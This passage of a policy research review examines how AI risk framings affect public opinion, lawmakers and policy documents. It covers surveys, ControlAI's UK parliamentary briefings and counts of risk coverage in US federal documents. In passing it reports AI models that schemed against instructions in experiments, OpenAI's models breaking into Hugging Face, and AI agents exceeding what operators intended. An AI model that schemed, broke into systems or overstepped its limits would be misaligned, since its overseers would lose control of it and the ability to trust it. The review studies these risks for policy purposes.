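In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues at New York University and Boston University surveyed 815 Americans before and after a longer reading session. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check whether reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 participants a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms.

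The team reported Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. Readers of the packet became more negative about AI's effect on society, and the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with the data fitting a change about 37 times better. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change, with the data fitting no change seven times better. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising after a packet of that kind.

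Lower confidence in testing would matter for policy because testing is one of the main tools of the present-hazard framing. But part of the shift could come from the questions themselves, since participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read, and everyone got the same questions in the same order. The result on AI's overall effect on society is more reliable.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

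Eighty-nine people completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 percent bracket to the 60–80 percent bracket. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

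The study is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. It also included no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether worry about them fell.

### Concern, priority and willingness to act

Warnings about catastrophe had an effect in Hoes and Gilardi's Zurich experiments but finished last in the message tests. These results can both hold, because the Zurich experiments measured what people believed about a risk, while the message tests measured what would get people to act on it.

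People report similar levels of concern about different AI risks. Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries, 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. These polls used different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, no one could have predicted from these figures that jobs would come first in the message test and existential risk last.

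Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70 percent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents could agree without deciding which other problems should get less attention. When the Seismic Foundation had people rank the use of AI against other problems, they placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

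The methods also differ in what they can show about displacement. In the Zurich experiments, a participant could rate both extinction and bias highly. In the American message test, participants had to choose, so one theme was bound to come last even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act. The test had no group that saw no messages, so nobody can tell whether they did. A forced choice can help a campaigner choose a message, but it can't show that concern for one risk reduces concern for another.

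The results are consistent with each other if many people worry somewhat more about extinction after reading about it, worry about deepfakes as much as before, and sign a petition only when it concerns their children's school or a nearby data center.

### From present harms to long-range concern

News about bias or job losses could also make people less worried about AI that escapes human control. This is how the reverse argument, that attention to present harms distracts from future ones, would apply to the public.

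Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms and asked participants to rate existential risks, so their design can test whether reading about immediate harms changes those ratings. The article charts the average ratings for every group in the June experiment, but it gives effect estimates only for the existential-risk headlines. The researchers have deposited their data at Harvard, so someone could calculate the effect of the immediate-harm headlines. The other studies don't provide that estimate. The American message test only ranked messages against each other, Hou's team had no group that read about present harms alone, and the Harvard audience heard one talk about extinction.

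This gap is serious for anyone who wants to use present harms to build support for long-range policy. A campaign on child safety could help both causes if stories about chatbots and children made people more receptive to warnings about loss of control. But it might weaken support for the rules its organizers wanted most if those stories made the long-range danger seem like a distraction.

### Limits of the evidence

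People encounter arguments about AI over months, from news, friends and work, but participants in the Zurich, New York and Harvard studies encountered them once and answered in the same session. An effect of a quarter of a point could fade by the next day or grow with repetition, and these studies didn't test which. Most of the evidence on action also records only what people said they would do.

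Misuse risk gets little attention in these experiments. The Zurich experiments contrasted existential risk with harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so they give no separate result for AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the American message test, weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that the most compelling story about AI concerned an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, even though that story was hypothetical and the others came from news reports. So a large-scale danger that hasn't happened yet can hold people's attention when it has a recognizable victim, and extinction may do badly partly because campaigners describe it in the abstract.

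These experiments all predate July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The British trial suggests that people act more readily on harm that is happening now. If so, loss of control might do better in a repeat of the tests, but extinction might not, because the break-in killed nobody.

None of the studies observed a committee, a regulator or a budget, so they don't show that a legislature can work on both kinds of risk at once, even if the public can worry about both. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public gives low priority, and AI is still one of those issues in their surveys. If they are right, officials' reactions matter more than these ratings, and researchers have to test those reactions directly, as one field experiment with legislators has done.

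## Evidence from lawmakers: a field experiment, surveys and briefings

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run a lab on AI governance at Purdue University, carried out that field experiment in late 2021. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and recorded which responded. They published the results in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023).

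### Emails to state legislators

Each office received one of six emails at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Some emails contained a story, and others neutral facts with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two versions, one stressing economic and geopolitical competition and the other stressing social and ethical effects. In an article about the study, Schiff and Schiff give as examples a story about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

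The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if ten offices in a hundred had engaged with the control email, about thirteen would have engaged with either of the others.

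Offices engaged equally with the economic and ethical versions, regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did states with less experience of AI policy.

The experiment did not test messages about extinction, and it took place a year before the release of ChatGPT. Its ethical emails dealt with current societal harms, so it is evidence that these harms can interest legislators as much as rivalry with China does. But clicks measure interest rather than support for a law. Part of the increase may also have occurred because the control email offered almost nothing about AI to click on.

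### Which frames reached Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether members of Congress pick up the public's way of talking about AI. He compared about five million Twitter messages on AI from the public with messages from members of the two Congresses that sat from 2017 to early 2021. He sorted both sets by their use of economic, geopolitical and ethical frames, then used time-series models to test whether changes in the public's messages helped predict later changes in the politicians' messages.

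When the public talked more about AI, this led policymakers to do the same, but only when the public discussed AI's economic side. Public talk about ethics did not lead Congress to pay more attention to ethics.

The Twitter result is hard to reconcile with the email experiment, where ethical messages did as well as economic ones. One possible reason is that the emails sent a specific story to a specific office, while politicians can easily ignore complaints on Twitter. The Twitter result is also weaker evidence about cause, because a news event could draw the public's attention first and Congress's a few days later. The three frames in the Twitter study did not include extinction either.

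### What state legislators said and what they passed

The Schiffs followed their emails with a survey, which they analyzed with the political scientist Robin Jacobson in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). The paper reports answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, about 2 percent of those invited. The respondents resembled state legislators overall in most respects, but 65 percent were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all legislators. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues are.

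Seventy-three percent of respondents considered AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern" rather than fairly easy to address, with little difference between the parties. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait. Support for particular laws was lower, at 64 percent for privacy legislation and 45 percent for requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation as the general approach, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

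Jacobson and colleagues also traced four AI regulations that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. The one in Idaho concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters of the bill first argued that such tools could introduce racial bias. A witness for the state's criminal defense attorneys, who opposed the bill, replied that bias in the existing bail system was real, while bias in algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem". The sponsor then shifted his argument to transparency, and legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The remaining bill, which required the tools' documents to be open to the public, passed unanimously.

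Illinois and Colorado followed a similar pattern. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report the race of applicants. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support after six academics backed it and legislators debated several problems besides race.

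Legislating on a present harm can still be difficult. In Idaho, an opponent dismissed algorithmic bias as speculative, much as others dismiss extinction. The bill survived because its sponsor found a version that people could support without agreeing about bias, but that version dropped the protection against bias. The study covered only enacted measures, so it can't show how often similar disputes kill bills.

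Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy area has the easiest politics. In these cases the areas were criminal justice, employment, insurance and privacy. People worried about loss of control over AI could use national security and cybersecurity in the same way.

The research organization RAND has more recent evidence on catastrophic risks, but it comes from specialists rather than lawmakers. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025. The experts thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks as the most promising options, and mandatory audits and safety standards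 among the least. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, so the experts' pessimism about what politicians would accept may be out of date.

### ControlAI's briefings on extinction

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), is the main counterexample to the view that only near-term framing works on politicians. It began asking British parliamentarians for support in late 2024 and spoke openly about extinction from the start. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and won the support of over 110 UK lawmakers for its campaign.

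Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, has described the method in two articles. The group had no contacts in Parliament, so it wrote to members cold and kept following up. Two staff members usually led each briefing and ended by asking the lawmaker to sign a public statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. About 42 percent were for members of the House of Commons, 35 percent for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

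When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but they were wrong. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority. It praises specialized AI for helping growth and public services, but warns that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to deliver on a promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. This wording makes the statement easier to sign, because signers can support it as a security warning without personally predicting extinction, and it doesn't mention a ban.

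In her earlier article, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explained what she thought persuaded lawmakers. She expected them to ask "How so?" and doubt her authority if she simply said that AI posed an extinction risk, so she showed them the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and let them read the signers' names. She also brought press articles and a poll in which 87 percent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before use, and described experiments in which existing models had schemed against their instructions.

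Much of this also appears in the present-hazard framing. The danger was in the future, but the evidence came from current models and the remedy resembled ordinary product safety. García Martínez also thinks deepfakes helped, because sexualized fake images led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate. This supports the argument that attention to present harms can help long-range concerns.

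A few listeners suspected technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a system that posed unacceptable risks, and a staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Still, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met by May 2025 supported the campaign. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, members began introducing their colleagues and support grew faster.

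### What followed in Parliament

The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. The first opened with a call for the government to protect humanity from superintelligence. In *AI Systems* (2026), from Parliament's official record, Hansard, Baroness Cass shared another peer's concern about chatbots and children but was "even more worried" about superintelligence.

The second debate, on January 29, was about an international moratorium. Lord Hunt, who had called the debate, and Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Several speakers wanted a moratorium, but others who took the danger seriously doubted that one could work. Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or a terrorist group develop the technology first.

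Some of the doubters wanted other rules instead. Lord Tarassenko asked the government to consult on giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law and on compelling companies to open their models for testing. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits. These requests, made in a debate about superintelligence, would also suit someone worried about present hazards.

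The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. She also mentioned £15 million for alignment research, but said she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation". Lord Clement-Jones had already argued that regulating at the point of use would come too late for a system that surpasses human intelligence in every domain, because people would have lost the ability to control it.

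The government repeated its position under a new prime minister. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a written answer from September to a question about international regulation of superintelligent AI. The answer again referred to regulation at the point of use, and to the institute's work with foreign partners. The government thus answered a long-range question with a policy for present hazards.

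In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's input and 11 co-sponsors. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), the amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. It mentions superintelligence only as a possible cause that the minister would have to consider in a report. This is a clear case of people writing a long-range worry into policy as a security problem, and an example of subsystem shopping. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

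In September, Sobel introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

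ControlAI also says its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. According to Andrea Miotti (2026) of ControlAI, the witnesses included two people from the group and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The hearings show that the campaign gained access to a legislature, but many of the witnesses already shared ControlAI's view.

### How much the campaign's record can show

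By lgonza's calculation, about 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who did not already support ControlAI's campaign signed after being briefed. Those lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so the rate can't be applied to members who ignored the emails. The campaign reported 125 supporters by May 2026, fewer than one in ten of all parliamentarians in the UK's national and devolved legislatures.

The signatures also depended on one another. ControlAI describes using its British supporters to make the subject easier to raise in Canada, Germany and the United States, and its growth in Britain relied on introductions between colleagues. This is sensible campaigning, but it makes later signatures weaker evidence of the argument's strength than earlier ones.

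Nearly all the figures come from the campaign or its allies. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They declare this conflict of interest.

The comparison is less favourable to ControlAI if it covers only MPs, who have to face voters. After sixteen months, ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But it began with wide public support and a sympathetic press, while ControlAI had about three people briefing politicians, most of whom hardly knew the subject. ControlAI's recruitment was impressive for a new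 issue, but the comparison can't show that talking about extinction was the reason. Persistence and good briefings might have won as many signatures for rules on fraud or child safety.

A better test would adapt the Schiffs' experiment. A campaign could randomly offer some parliamentarians a briefing on extinction and others a briefing on cyberattacks or risks to children, then ask them all to support the same regulation. Counting signatures among everyone invited, including those who declined to meet, would avoid self-selection bias.

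Even strong evidence that a campaign wins lawmakers' signatures would not show that those lawmakers will support legislation. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began, and lgonza could find no other sitting legislator anywhere who had. But Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* later reported that Lieu, by then co-chair of the House task force on AI, was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI. He said fear of frontier models was not enough, because he would have to know "what is the threat or the harm that we’re trying to stop".

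In Britain, access to ministers matters too, because the government controls most of the parliamentary time for legislation. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This shows that the campaign was mostly persuading people who could not introduce government legislation themselves. It doesn't prove that industry blocked a bill, because ministers meet companies for many reasons.

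Events may explain some of the later attention. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described several cases that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, in a statement to Parliament on September 7, 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). A month later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted him as refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm.

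In November a Commons committee proposed a much broader program than a ban. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to halt deployment. The committee based its case on recent incidents and on the economic value of public trust. The Commons scheduled its first chamber debate on regulating advanced AI for the day after the report appeared (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

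ControlAI's first hundred signatures and the two Lords debates came before the summer's incidents, so the incidents can't explain them. The incidents are a more likely reason for the government's change of tone in the autumn. On November 30, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

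## Counting which risks policy documents cover

Lawmakers' interest in a risk doesn't guarantee that it gets into policy. A more direct check is to count how many policy documents in a large set mention each risk and how many set out measures against it.

### How a language model scored the documents

The main source for such counts is AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and other documents that deal directly with AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs the archive, and most of the documents are American. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot in which researchers from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogs AI risks, used a language model to score more than 950 of these documents. The researchers have since extended the scoring to over 1,000.

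The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on 24 kinds of risk, taken from a review of 74 earlier frameworks. They range from discrimination and fraud to "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", or misaligned goals for short. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly with no specific measures, and a 3 means it gives measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The researchers call a 3 "good coverage". In the five steps of uptake, a 2 means that the document names the risk, and a 3 comes close to giving somebody a duty. Neither score shows that anyone can test for the risk or enforce a rule about it.

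The team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents are a small sample for checking 24 categories, because a rare risk may appear in only one or none. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has warned that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents with a lot of governance language. Its staff spot-check the results, and a systematic validation is still under way.

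The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* listed "governance failure" among the most covered risks but cautioned that this result was unreliable because the model had not interpreted the term well enough. Under the scoring rules, a description of an oversight body counts only if the document explains how that body might fail. The category still came second in the federal study described next, so its count remains doubtful.

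### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) used these scores to examine 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Breadth is the share of these documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that reach good coverage. The table gives both for eleven of the 24 risks.

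| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 43% |
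| Misaligned goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 5% |

(The study's appendix prints the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks under each other's headings. This is probably a slip in the layout, but those two rows need some caution.)

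Security vulnerabilities appear in nearly nine times as many documents as misaligned goals. The gap is almost as wide for good coverage, which 10.7 percent of all the documents give to security and 1.5 percent give to misaligned goals. Taken alone, this comparison suggests that policy documents cover present hazards far more than distant ones.

But the documents cover some present harms no better than misaligned goals. Environmental harm appears in the same number of documents, and only two of them cover it well. Slightly fewer documents mention inequality and job quality, and slightly fewer cover them well. Only one document in the collection covers concentration of power well.

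More documents cover dangerous capabilities than cover discrimination. The dangerous capabilities category includes AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as hacking, weapons design, deception or spreading copies of itself, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. Some federal documents therefore probably raise loss of control under this category, in which case the 38 mentions of misaligned goals understate that concern. The published counts don't separate the three causes, and adding the counts for dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals could count some documents twice.

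Misaligned goals compare better with security on depth of coverage than on breadth. Of the documents that mention misaligned goals, 26 percent cover them well, compared with 22 percent for security. This is probably because many documents on other subjects mention security in passing, while misaligned goals come up mainly in documents that are already about advanced AI. If the model overrated two of the ten documents with good coverage of misaligned goals, the figure would drop to 21 percent, below the one for security.

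Still, drafters who bring up misaligned goals seem about as likely to attach measures to them as drafters who bring up security are to attach measures to security. The larger obstacle for misaligned goals is being mentioned in the first place, since 646 of the 684 documents never name the risk.

### Time horizon or fit with existing rules

Hung and colleagues suggest that policy documents more often mention risks that match established regulatory categories, such as privacy and system security. A simple preference for present risks over future ones would not explain the pattern, because job quality and environmental harm would then rank near the top and dangerous capabilities near the bottom. The researchers think risks that match existing categories are also more likely to get practical detail, but their figures support this claim less well than the one about mentions. The documents cover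 privacy and security in moderate depth, much less than discrimination, toxic content and weapons.

"Fit" also has to mean something narrower than having a regulator. The United States has had environmental and labor agencies for decades, yet the documents give little coverage to AI's environmental and job risks. This may be partly because existing law already applies to them. AGORA leaves out general laws by design, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* gives securities regulation, civil rights law and the common law of torts as examples. The archive therefore wouldn't include a general pollution law, even one that applied to data centers.

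The kind of harm may be another part of the explanation. Hung and colleagues note that gaps tend to occur where harm is indirect or gradual, where it is politically or technically complex, or where nobody is clearly responsible. A law can order a company to find and close a security hole, but no single company causes a general decline in job quality. Developers are responsible for misaligned goals, but legislators can't yet require a procedure that removes them. On this view, drafters favor risks for which they can identify both someone to regulate and an action to require. Present hazards meet both conditions more often than long-range ones, but not always.

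The federal government's own work also affects which risks the documents cover. National security comes up in 415 of the documents, and 68 percent of those discuss it in detail. This emphasis probably increases coverage of risks from dangerous capabilities and weapons. Finance comes up in only 93 documents, although experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. General financial regulation may fill some of that gap.

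### What experts consider most dangerous

The expert ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to catastrophe by late 2030. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy.

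With no new measures against AI risks, the experts put the chance at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons, 18 percent for concentration of power, and about 17 percent for misaligned goals. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts, the estimates fell to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities, 12 percent for cyberattacks and weapons, 11 percent for concentration of power, and 9 percent for misaligned goals. Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent.

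Compared with these estimates, federal documents neglect concentration of power even more than misaligned goals. They also give little space to present harms to jobs and the environment, where the experts foresaw a substantial chance of catastrophe even after reasonable precautions. So the gap between expert opinion and policy includes both present and future risks.

The percentages are shaky because a loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, and experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind for different risks. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. For the severity ratings, experts assessed only risks in their own fields, which could push up the estimates if people tend to think their own subject is especially important. When all the experts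 chose three top concerns from the full list, they spread their votes widely, and cyberattacks and weapons came first with only 26.8 percent.

The five-year horizon also limits what the survey can show about long-horizon alignment. Someone who expects the worst danger from systems built in the 2030s could reasonably have given misaligned goals a low score, so the 17 percent estimate concerns misalignment as a fairly near danger.

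### State committees and African governments

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used the same 24 risks but had people do the coding, on reports from 18 US state committees set up to study AI. None of the reports mentioned misaligned goals, although 48 percent of the research papers used to compile the MIT list did. Discrimination appeared in 61 percent of the reports, inequality and job quality in 44 percent, and cyberattacks and weapons in 16 percent.

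This is useful support for the federal result, because language model errors can't explain it. The comparison with research is less fair, since the papers set out to classify AI risks and would therefore list more of them. The reports also range from 5 to 100 pages, and a risk counted as covered if a report mentioned it even once.

State committees brought up jobs far more often than federal documents did. A committee report surveys a whole subject, so its writers can name a problem without proposing a law on it. Many federal documents are bills with a narrow purpose. Job quality may come up more often when writers only have to name a risk than when they have to draft a measure against it. The state reports did not mention misaligned goals, even though naming them would have taken almost no effort.

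African governments show a similar preference for near-term risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the national AI strategies or frameworks of thirteen countries. Economic development was the dominant theme almost everywhere. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". When governments discussed risks, they mostly named disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. They paid little attention to concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

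Iluobe and Selvan's explanation, which resembles that of Hung and colleagues, is that near-term risks suit familiar kinds of regulation, have identifiable victims and create political pressure at home. But their study can't separate this explanation from time horizon as well as the federal counts can, because they grouped concentration of power and misaligned AI together as "structural" risks. They also coded each document's overall attention to safety and did not publish a count for each risk. Exceptions to the pattern include Kenya, whose strategy treats the power of technology platforms as a problem for government, and Morocco, which has put more emphasis than other African countries on the risks of advanced AI.

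Most of these countries buy frontier AI from abroad. Their governments may doubt that a national law could affect how an American or Chinese company trains its models, which would give even officials who worry about alignment a reason to leave it out.

### Jobs in 33 parliaments

Job loss ranked first in the American message test, so it is a good case for checking whether a present harm with public appeal leads politicians to offer protection. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation narrowed these to 19,411, and they used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. Their checks were far more extensive than those in the AGORA pilot. The model's relevance labels matched the lead human coder's on 97.8 percent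 of the 538 speeches compared.

The share of speeches on AI that dealt with work rose from 18 percent in 2023 to about 34 percent in early 2026. When speakers described AI as a threat to work, more than half of what they said concerned lost jobs and insecure incomes. Yet 55.2 percent of the remedies they proposed were investment and other support to speed up AI adoption. Regulation or restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers, such as income support or shorter hours, 2.3 percent.

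Among speeches in favor of regulation, copyright and protection for creative work and the media were the largest topic, at 36 percent. Topics related to control over AI in the workplace (algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight) together accounted for only 13 percent.

About nine in ten speeches from radical-left parties that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, while most speakers on the right, including the radical right, described it as an opportunity. Presenting AI as a present danger to jobs doesn't determine what a government should do about it, and most parties have so far favored adopting more AI. Because Chueri and Törnberg studied only speeches about work, their results can't show whether parliaments gave jobs more attention than alignment.

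### How the choice of documents changes the answer

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a smaller exercise posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, produced nearly the opposite ranking. It scored prominent AI policies on a scale where the top score, 3, means a provision is backed by enforcement. Alignment and control averaged 1.04, the highest of eight categories. Long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67, human and societal risks 0.35, and economic risks 0.30, the lowest.

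The two results can both be right. Prominent AI policies include many that governments and companies wrote for frontier models, where alignment is an obvious subject. AGORA's federal documents also include bills on weather forecasting and staff training that happen to involve AI. The smaller set is better for judging whether specialists in frontier AI policy have forgotten alignment, and the larger one is better for judging how far the concern has spread through government. Enforcement was rare even among the prominent policies. Only 2 percent of the scores were 3s, and *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* found almost all of those in two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

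The federal count also weights failed bills the same as statutes, and minor training programs the same as major executive orders. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) refers to a separate analysis of 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, so enacted laws are probably a minority of the 684 documents. A risk could rank high in this count because members of Congress repeatedly proposed bills about it that never passed.

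Scoring errors matter most for the rarest risks. If the model wrongly marked 2 percent of the documents that don't mention misaligned goals as mentioning them, about 13 of the 38 mentions counted would be false, or a third. The same error rate for security would produce about seven false mentions out of 332. Errors of this size wouldn't erase the broad gap between the two risks, but they might erase small differences among the rare risks.

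The corpus ends six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it excludes state laws such as California's SB 53. The archive it draws on, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), is more current and reached version 1.30.0 in June. Repeating the count on a later version could show whether the break-in led drafters to mention misaligned goals more often.

Even a perfect count would not establish that one risk displaced another in policy documents. Hung and colleagues pooled six years of documents, so their totals can't show whether attention to misaligned goals fell as attention to security rose. Yearly counts could show this, but explaining the shift would require the drafting histories of particular bills.

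## How US frontier AI bills came to define catastrophic risk

In recent US frontier AI laws, catastrophic risk means a risk of harm above a set number of casualties or amount of damage, caused in one of the ways the law lists. California lawmakers developed this definition in two bills, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and New York then copied it. California committee staff publish an analysis before a hearing that gives the bill's current wording and the arguments for and against it. These analyses show when a phrase changed and sometimes who wanted the change.

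### SB 1047 and the argument from extinction

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the group that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

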